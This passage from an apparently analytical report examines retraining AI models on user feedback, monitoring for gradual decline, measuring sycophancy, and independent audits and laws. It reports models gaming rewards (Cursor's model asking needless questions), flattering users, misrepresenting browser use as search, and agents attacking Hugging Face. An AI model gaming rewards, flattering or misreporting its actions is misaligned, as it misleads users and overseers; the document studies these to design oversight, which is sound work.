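The second model does less work and has the better rate. It would probably also get fewer dissatisfied replies, since users who answer a question are not complaining. Nothing in Cursor's account indicates that this explains the gains in its A/B test, but the results omit the two versions' editing rates, which would show whether it does.

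The account also omits how Cursor changed the reward, how long the company took to notice the questions, and whether a fixed limit or someone's curiosity prompted the investigation. It does not include how many users received the affected versions, or whether Cursor went back to an older checkpoint in the meantime.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how the company collects and scores data can become a source of reward. They still think cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score, because real users object and their complaints alert the company to each attempt.

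Cursor's two examples only partly support this. Users presumably noticed when a task ended in a broken tool call, but Cursor was discarding those records, so the users' annoyance didn't affect the reward. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it tracked how often the model edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation. Real use adds the chance of finding evidence that contradicts the reward, but a company benefits from that only if it also measures things outside the reward.

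The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. For code it partly does, since a program that crashes will soon annoy the person who asked for it. The reward is less reliable for a security hole that nobody exploits for a year, because the edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success that whole time. It also misses problems that fall on a colleague who later has to maintain the code.

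Monitoring by user feedback fails most clearly when users like the fault. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than usual. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably penalise such responses either.

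The ratings don't show that these users were harmed, and some may have had good reasons to defer to the chatbot. But the people best placed to report a problem were often pleased. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a partial counterexample, because users exposed its flattery within days. However, they did this by complaining in public, after the A/B test had favoured the update.

### How small losses add up

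Suppose that every checkpoint gives 0.5% fewer correct answers than the one before. After thirty checkpoints the share that remains is

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86

so the model has lost about 14%. At five hours per checkpoint, this takes 150 hours, or just over six days. After a month at the same pace it would have lost about half.

This is a pessimistic case, because it assumes every change goes in the same direction. If each checkpoint were equally likely to gain or lose 0.5%, the typical change after thirty would be less than 3% either way. But the changes from training aren't purely random. A reward that slightly favours agreeable answers favours them in every cycle, so a steady decline is a realistic worry.

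The table shows how many answers experts would need to grade from each of two versions for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, assuming the older version is right 80% of the time.

| Loss since the older version | Checkpoints | Time | Answers graded per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 5 hours | About 158,000 |
| 2% | 4 | 20 hours | About 10,000 |
| 10% | 21 | 4.4 days | About 440 |
| 14% | 30 | 6.3 days | About 230 |

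A small panel of experts could find the loss within a week by comparing the current checkpoint with one that the company had set aside at the start, but no panel could find it by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it. A rule that compares each version only with its predecessor also offers little protection. If each version may be worse than its predecessor by a fraction m, quality after k versions can fall to (1 − m)ᵏ of its starting level, which approaches zero as k grows. If no version may be worse than a fixed reference by more than a fraction M, quality cannot fall below 1 − M of the reference level, however many versions follow.

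*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines the same problem in medical software, where statisticians call it bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposed update made one of two accuracy measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. A rule that allowed each update to lose up to five points relative to the last approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values.

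Comparing updates only with a fixed reference is not enough. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, the rule that compared each update only with the first version performed worst. Once a product is much better than its first version, this rule allows it to lose everything it has gained. The rules that compared each update with all previously approved versions avoided both problems, but in this second simulation, comparing only with the last version gave the best average accuracy because it approved good updates more readily.

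A company with hundreds of checkpoints can't compare each one with all the others. It could instead keep two for comparison, a fixed version from the start of the year and the best version since then, and replace the best version only when another clearly beats it. This is close to one of Feng's methods. The formal guarantees of those methods assume that the patients stay much the same, so a company whose users change needs to run the old and new versions on the same recent requests.

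### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict how often a new model will produce faulty replies. The company takes real conversations from users who allow such use, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. AI models then judge the new replies and count the faults. If a fault appears in 15 of every 100,000 new replies, the company predicts the same rate after release and can later check whether it was right.

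Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5-series models, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and both methods applied, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The models were also much less likely to treat replayed conversations as tests than traditional test prompts. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for live conversations, while it classified almost all of the traditional prompts as tests.

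The method was less good at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It beat that assumption for only three of the nine faults whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The method is therefore poorly suited to comparing one five-hour checkpoint with the next, but better suited to finding what has changed in a month. A company can also replay the same conversations with the old version and compare the two replays, which should cancel some of the bias they share.

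Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replays and the live product. They suspect the main reason was that they had generated the replays with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected.

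Tools are harder to imitate because their responses depend on files and websites that keep changing. This matters most for a product like Composer, whose work consists mostly of tool calls. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a second model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a judge picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Even a perfect replay would miss rare faults, and OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Because a replay regenerates a single reply, it also cannot show how a user would have responded to a month of slightly warmer replies.

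### Measuring sycophancy in live conversations

Replays forecast a product's behaviour, but a company also needs to measure what the product actually does. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a useful example because it measures a fault that thumbs ratings tend to reward.

Anthropic drew a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

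| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

The rate of sycophancy varied widely by topic. Relationships made up 12% of these conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, because their rate was 25%. Anthropic therefore concentrated on relationships rather than spirituality, which had a higher rate but fewer conversations. The last two rows don't quite fit the first. If people pushed back in roughly 15% of conversations, as Anthropic's other figures suggest, the overall rate should be at least 10%. The gap is small and doesn't affect the main finding.

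Anthropic then generated artificial relationship conversations, built around the ways people push back, and used them in training. To test the new models, it gave them the opening of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic acknowledges that many other things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. Because the test uses only situations where earlier models failed, it would also be a poor way to find new faults.

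To detect a change after retraining, the company would have to repeat the original measurement on fresh random samples. Detecting a rise from 9% to 12% with 80% power would take about 1,600 guidance conversations from each period, which at these proportions means sampling about 28,000 users. A large chatbot company could do this every day. It should keep the judge and its instructions fixed, or regrade the old sample whenever it changes them, because otherwise a stricter judge would make the chatbot seem to have gotten worse. People also need to check the judge's grades, as Anthropic did by hand for a small subset, using conversations that users had given it permission to read.

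### A monitoring plan

A company that retrains continuously could divide the work as follows.

| Check | How often | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests and counts of behaviour | Every checkpoint | The last version and a fixed older one |
| Replayed conversations | Daily | The fixed older version |
| Review of complaints | Daily | A random sample of other conversations |
| Answers graded by people | Weekly | The fixed older version, with labels hidden |

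Monitoring should count behaviors the reward doesn't cover, such as how often the model edits, asks a question, refuses or says goodbye. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor monitors the software around its models in live use. Cursor tracks how much of the agent's code remains after fixed periods, and a language model checks users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error message. Unexplained tool errors trigger an alert when they exceed a fixed rate. For errors Cursor expects occasionally, the alert threshold depends on the usual rate for that tool and model.

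Alerts that compare an error rate with its usual level can miss a slow change if the usual level keeps updating. Suppose an alert requires a 50% rise over the previous week. An error that grows by 20% a week will never trigger it, but will go from 1% of calls to about 9% in twelve weeks. The company also needs an alert with a fixed limit.

The number of faults recorded in live use also varies for reasons unrelated to training. In OpenAI's data, the frequency of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. A company that retrains its model continuously should therefore keep serving the older version to a small random group of users. If complaints rise in both groups, the new checkpoint is probably not the cause.

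Complaints are useful for finding faults that appear only after someone acts on an answer. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had model judges examine ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user lost all their data by running a spreadsheet macro that ChatGPT had written after guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant instead of asking. Sheahan uses mood to choose which conversations to examine, not to train the model. This is wise, because training a model to keep users cheerful would remove the mood changes that help reviewers find faults.

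If someone seems upset in 10% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they contain only about 18% of all violations (0.2 / 1.1). The other 82% are in conversations where nobody seemed upset, so the weekly human sample should be drawn at random from all conversations.

The company should set limits for each metric before it sees the results. When OpenAI first counted how often its model mentioned goblins, it did not think the rise especially alarming, and it took some months to find the cause. The limits also have to catch both increases and decreases. Cursor, for example, tests for too much editing, but its reward led the model to edit too little.

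Strict limits cause false alarms. With 20 independent counts, five checkpoints a day and the usual 5% significance threshold, a model that never changed would set off about five alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce false alarms to about one every four days. A reasonable rule is that one alarm holds back the next checkpoint and a second, on fresh data, triggers a rollback. One confirmed case of grave harm should be enough to trigger a rollback.

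Rolling back to the previous checkpoint may not help, because a fault that develops slowly will be in that one too. The company should return to the last version that passed human review, and it has to stop training until it finds the cause. If Cursor had restored an older Composer and kept the same reward, the model would have learned to ask needless questions again.

The company should name in advance a person with the authority to stop training. A five-hour loop can produce three new checkpoints between six in the evening and nine the next morning, so a deputy must be on call at night, and training should pause automatically if neither person responds to an alarm. If it stops training, a company like Cursor loses some hours of improvement on a model that it was going to replace that day anyway.

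## Commissioning and carrying out an independent audit

The company runs every check described so far, including the ones meant to restrain it. It chooses the reviewers, sets the pass marks and decides whether outsiders learn the result. In an independent audit, the auditor makes at least some of those decisions instead.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for commissioning an independent audit. People who have worked closely together on a product tend to share its assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves. They also feel pressure to approve releases on time, which an outside auditor shouldn't feel. Customers can't verify a company's claims from what it publishes, because much of the evidence is confidential for good reasons, but an auditor can examine that evidence on their behalf.

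The April 2025 GPT-4o update shows both the value and the limits of an outside auditor. An auditor free to choose its own tests might well have run the sycophancy test that OpenAI's release process lacked. But an auditor who arrived that month would have known the earlier models less well than the OpenAI staff who sensed that something was off.

### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee must never depend on the result, but that this rule is not enough. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company, and impose a waiting period on people who move from the auditor to the company or the reverse. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for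 an easy audit.

Control over an audit's scope matters as much as money. Suppose a company adds a thumbs reward only to the model on its free plan, then commissions an audit of the model on its paid plan. The auditor could truthfully report finding no problems. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, and propose letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the inquiry as they learn more.

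If companies can block publication, readers will see a biased sample of audits. For example, if ten companies commission audits and the four that do badly suppress their reports, the public sees only the six passes. A company should have a fixed period to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets, but no say over the conclusions.

Finally, an auditor can't change the model, so the company should name someone to act on the report. That person must answer each recommendation by a set date and give written reasons for rejecting any of them. They should not be the manager whose decision the auditor criticised.

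### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December, a group of US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies* puts their number at 42. The Attorneys General argued that giving human feedback too much influence in training, for instance by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, can make a chatbot more sycophantic, and they cited OpenAI's own account of its withdrawn update.

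The attorneys general asked the companies to submit their models to outside audits that state and federal regulators could review. They wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release and publish their findings "without prior approval from the company". They also asked companies to separate revenue optimisation from safety decisions, make named executives responsible for sycophancy, and judge leaders partly on safety outcomes.

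Under another request, a company that detects sycophantic or delusional outputs would publish the specific changes it made to its training data, fine-tuning and evaluation. This would reveal more about training signals than the European and Californian disclosures do, but it would apply only after someone had noticed a fault.

The attorneys general left the audits largely undefined. They set no pass mark and did not specify who should choose or pay the auditors. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, so the wrong answer the tenant received about her deposit would count. The audits could therefore cover ordinary errors, but every chatbot gives some false answers, and an auditor would need to know how many are acceptable.

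They also took it as established that training on human feedback encourages sycophancy, but the findings from research on open models are mixed. This is a good reason for an audit, which could establish whether the training had this effect in a particular product.

The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, but their letter created no new legal duty. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws, such as those on defective products and deceptive practices.

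### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues are more precise about what auditors should see. They propose four levels of audit and describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a test interface, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, part of the training data, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
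| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

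At the first level, auditors can compare two versions' answers but must rely on the company's account of how it trained them. An audit of a training signal therefore needs roughly the second level. It would also stretch the scope that Brundage and colleagues have in mind, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, self-harm and errors that harm the user, but excludes incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. A chatbot that became slightly worse at housing law could fall inside or outside that scope.

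### Auditing one claim

Suppose the company behind the tenant's chatbot tells customers that training on thumbs-up clicks improved the system. Before asking for any data, the auditor should get the company to specify which two versions it is comparing, what "improved" means and how large the improvement was. The auditor then writes down what result would refute the claim, as in a good internal review.

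| Step | Access needed | What the auditor can still conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the signal's definition and every change to it | Labelling rules, filters and reward weights, with dates | Whether answers changed, but not what the company rewarded |
| Trace rewards to users' actions | Reward records and event logs | Whether the company can account for clicks that the auditor made itself |
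| Rerun the analysis of live experiments | A list of all experiments, and results for each user without names | Whether the published figures are consistent |
| Have new reviewers compare the versions blind | Both versions, set up as users had them | How well the current public version performs |
| Request an ablation | The company's computers and staff, to retrain without the signal | Whether the new version is better, but not why |
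| Check how the company handled warnings | Test reports, messages, release records and interviews | Only what the company or its staff have disclosed |
| Report | The right to publish | Something useful to the board, but nothing the public can rely on |

A company can raise a signal just by redefining it. Suppose it collects 4,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down in February, for 80% approval. In March it starts counting each copied answer as a thumbs-up, which adds 3,000. Approval rises to 7,000 out of 8,000, or 87.5%, although users are behaving exactly as before. The auditor should calculate the figures for both months under both definitions, and also needs the history of the reward weights, since the company may have changed a weight and the definition in the same update.

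The auditor traces a random sample of rewards back to the click, conversation and filter that produced each one. If all 300 rewards in a sample match a real event, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all rewards have no matching event, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The auditor also has to start from events in users' sessions and check what rewards they received. A sample of sessions would have quickly turned up the broken tool calls that Cursor discarded, which would not have appeared in a sample of rewards.

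An auditor with no access to the logs can still open accounts, rate some answers and ask the company what happened to those ratings. The company should not know in advance which accounts belong to the auditor. If its software loses 5% of thumbs-down ratings, an auditor who submits 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The company may have good reasons for leaving a rating out of training, but it should be able to give a reason for each one it leaves out.

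**Live experiments.** Here the auditor's main concern is what the company left out. Imagine that the company tested 12 versions trained on thumbs data and announced three, each with a 3% gain in returning users. If the other nine lost an average of 0.5%, the average over all 12 is

(3 × 3% + 9 × (−0.5%)) / 12 ≈ 0.4%

The company might have had a sound reason to abandon some experiments, such as a software fault, but it should have recorded that reason at the time. The auditor can check that the list of experiments is complete by comparing it with the records of the system that assigns users to them.

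A simpler check uses only the number of users in each group. If the company meant to split 100,000 users evenly but the groups contain 50,600 and 49,400, the gap is 1,200, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √100,000 ≈ 316. A gap nearly four times that size almost certainly means something removed users from one group, perhaps a filter that drops people who left early. The auditor shouldn't trust the comparison until the company explains the gap.

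**Blind review.** The auditor draws its own prompts, recruits reviewers who have never worked on the product, and follows the same rules on sample size and hidden labels as a good internal review. The version in the test interface may not be the one that users get, so the auditor should also put the same prompts to the public product and compare the answers. The company may also learn from the test, so Brundage and colleagues would have it promise not to read, keep or train on the auditor's prompts. They also suggest hiding distinctive text among the prompts so that auditors can later detect a model trained on them.

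If the company has deleted the old version, the auditor can take prompts from the old logs, have the new version answer them, and show reviewers the old and new answers side by side.

**Ablation.** Even a clear win in the blind review would not prove the company's claim. In the invented results below, experts graded answers from three versions.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Old version | 70% |
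| New version, with the thumbs reward and other changes | 76% |
| New version, retrained without the thumbs reward | 82% |

The new version is better than the old one, and the thumbs reward made the new version worse. With about 850 graded answers per version, the auditor would have at least an 80% chance of detecting each of these differences. The auditor should also ask for a second training run of each new version with different random settings. If two runs without the reward scored 76% and 82%, the gap in the table would mean very little.

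This is the request a company is most likely to refuse, because training is expensive. A smaller model or a shorter run would cost less, though the signal may affect a small model differently. If the company won't do even that, the auditor should report that nobody knows whether the signal helped.

An auditor should sample from all the warnings that reviewers raised in a year and check what the company did about each one. Looking only at releases that went wrong is less fair to managers, because by then everyone knows which warnings were right. The auditor should also interview current and former employees privately. With access to OpenAI's messages, an auditor could probably quickly settle the dispute over whether anyone there identified sycophancy before the April 2025 release.

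The audit report should judge each part of the claim separately. In this example, the auditor would report that the new version was more accurate, that the thumbs reward reduced the gain, and that the company's published average left out nine experiments. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to state its level of assurance and anything the auditor could not examine. If a company withholds access without a good reason, they would have auditors count this against it, as financial auditors already do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do best to refuse access.

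### Users' conversations

The tenant may have let the company use her conversation for training, but she probably didn't expect a stranger from an auditing firm to read it. Much of the audit can be done without reading users' conversations. The auditor can rerun an experiment using random codes in place of names, and can check most labels from the event log alone. For the blind review, the auditor can write prompts or recruit volunteers to donate their own conversations.

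When someone has to read real conversations, a sample of a few hundred is usually enough. Brundage and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries use, such as having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, with legal penalties for leaks. Auditors can also run their analysis inside a sealed computing environment and take out only the results. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tested the approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

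Removing personal details can make an answer impossible to assess. If a filter deletes "Scotland" from the tenant's question, a housing lawyer can't tell whether the answer was right. The filter should remove her name and street but keep the jurisdiction. Published results can also identify people, for example if a table has a row for two users with the same rare illness. The auditor can examine such small groups inside the sealed environment and publish only figures that cover, say, 20 people or more.

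The auditor also needs to know how many of the rated conversations used to train the model came from users who had opted out of training. It can get this count without reading anything those users wrote.

### Current duties and pledges

In the United States, only Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors. The governor signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable kind, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

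Auditors will have access to all necessary materials, subject to the developer's confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, auditors must not have a financial interest in the developer, a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

However, the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes as a framework for catastrophic risks. The audit would not normally cover a reward based on users' thumbs ratings that made a chatbot flatter them or misstate housing law. The Illinois attorney general signed the December letter, and only his office can enforce the new law, but the audits it requires are not aimed at the faults he complained about.

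California's two laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, mainly concern who may call themselves an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which his office describes as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. A verification organisation could choose to examine training signals, but the scheme does not require developers to undergo an assessment.

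Other legislators are considering stronger audit requirements. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire government-licensed auditors, and a Virginia law that orders officials to study a similar scheme.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or gain unintended access to other systems. It does not mention sycophancy,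 although every company that signed except Nvidia had received the attorneys general's letter.

The accord includes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any agreed standards to audit against.

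Anthropic also pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could be more useful than annual auditors for the problems discussed here, because they could question a reward weight before training starts. But the companies can drop these pledges whenever they want, and an evaluator assigned only to cyberattacks won't see the weight on thumbs-up clicks.

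The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering usage signals, though it is an older law written for social media and search. Cooley (2026) mentions it as part of the trend that Illinois followed. Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. A company whose report is not fully positive has one month to set out how it will respond, and must justify any recommendation it rejects.

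These audits cover the company's duties under the Act, which include assessing whether its recommendation algorithms endanger users' well-being. An auditor could therefore ask whether training a feed on clicks harms people. The rule applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

| Measure | Audit required? | Start | Auditor's access | Does it reach training signals and ordinary quality? |
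|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, for designated services | 2023 | Relevant data and premises | Signals, where they create systemic risks; not ordinary quality |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | 2028 | All necessary materials | No, catastrophic risks only |
| California SB 813 | No, voluntary | In force January 2027; state to certify organisations by January 2028 | By agreement | Possible, but not required |
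| California AB 1405 | No, registers auditors | Signed September 2026 | By agreement | Not in itself |
| White House accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Auditors due by end of 2026 | By agreement | Mainly severe risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised, but not enforceable | Pledged September 2026 | Up to the company | Only if the company allows it |

None of these measures requires anyone to audit a claim that a usage signal improved a product. For now, such an audit will happen only if a company volunteers or a large customer requires it by contract.

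### Objections and replies

Audits are expensive. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just meets the Illinois threshold, but 10% for a start-up that earns $10 million. The expense can include access to models as well as staff time. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models when it investigated a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, which Senator Jerry McNerney's office has posted.

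A narrower audit can be much cheaper. Reviewers need 130 hours for 780 blind comparisons, which would cost $13,000 at $100 an hour. Checking the signal's definition and the size of the experimental groups would add little to the cost. A small company could start with the comparisons and these checks, and pay for an ablation only if the results were suspicious.

Companies also have secrets to protect, since published reward weights would help competitors and anyone who wanted to manipulate the signal. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weak one against letting an auditor see it, because companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. An auditor who works for several rivals may still carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they also count the spread of good safety practices between companies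 as a benefit of auditing, and it may be hard to get that benefit without some trade secrets spreading too.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. A product retrained every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year, and the second level of audit takes months, so no auditor could approve each version. An auditor could instead verify the process, for example by checking that the company compares new versions with a fixed older one and stops training when an alarm goes off. Brundage and colleagues would combine yearly reviews of matters that change slowly, such as who makes decisions, with extra reviews after major releases and automatic monitoring of the rest. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the conditions behind them changed. A company that plans to keep training on clicks can still learn from an audit of last year's model.

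The hardest problem is auditors' financial dependence on their clients. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories would get about 17% of its fees from each if they all paid the same. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, at least until auditors find other business.

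An auditor can depend on a developer for more than money. OpenAI gave METR $400,000 worth of model access for free, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as one that was involved in the attack. A sceptic could reasonably object to both, though neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong.

For the third level of audit, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each developer's auditor. A company then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work, but it could still cut off a strict auditor's access to its logs and models. The auditor therefore also needs a right of access, either in law or in a contract that the company can't cancel after a bad result.

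## What outside examinations have found

Outsiders can test a usage signal without seeing the company's records if the public can use the product both with the signal and without it. This was possible on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), where users could choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed.

### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

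In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also wanted the tweets the algorithm picked.

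Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

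| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

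If ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.06 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the gap of −0.18 would mean about 45%. So the algorithm was barely better than the chronological feed at choosing what people said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets.

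This directly tests a usage signal because the researchers judged the system by something other than the engagement it predicted. The participants' answers are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by those answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

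The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and each session captured only a single moment. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them. This probably reduced the measured differences between the two feeds.

Twitter's algorithm chose among tweets that people had written, whereas a chatbot trained on engagement can learn to write new kinds of answers. We therefore can't estimate from the study how large the same gap would be for a chatbot. The study does show that optimizing for a signal can increase use substantially while hardly improving what people say they get from the product.

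### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena scores chatbots using votes from users. Anyone can enter a prompt on the site, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model's score also depends on how strong its opponents were. Developers advertise high scores and can also train on the prompts and votes, so the votes are both a measure of the models and something developers optimize for. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

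*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers had no special access to the site's records and combined public datasets, contests they collected from the site, and data that one developer, Cohere, had received for its own models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, chance alone would add about 20 points. The versions probably did differ, so the count alone doesn't show how much of any gain was luck.

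Access to the data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of contests that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer. The organisers had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. Removing models makes scores less reliable because the ranking relies on chains of contests to compare models that were never paired directly.

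To measure the effect of training on Chatbot Arena data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They treat this as evidence of overfitting to the site. The increase alone doesn't prove that, since a model that gets better at answering the questions people ask on Chatbot Arena may be more useful to those people. A stronger test would have experts grade the same models' answers for accuracy on prompts from other sources.

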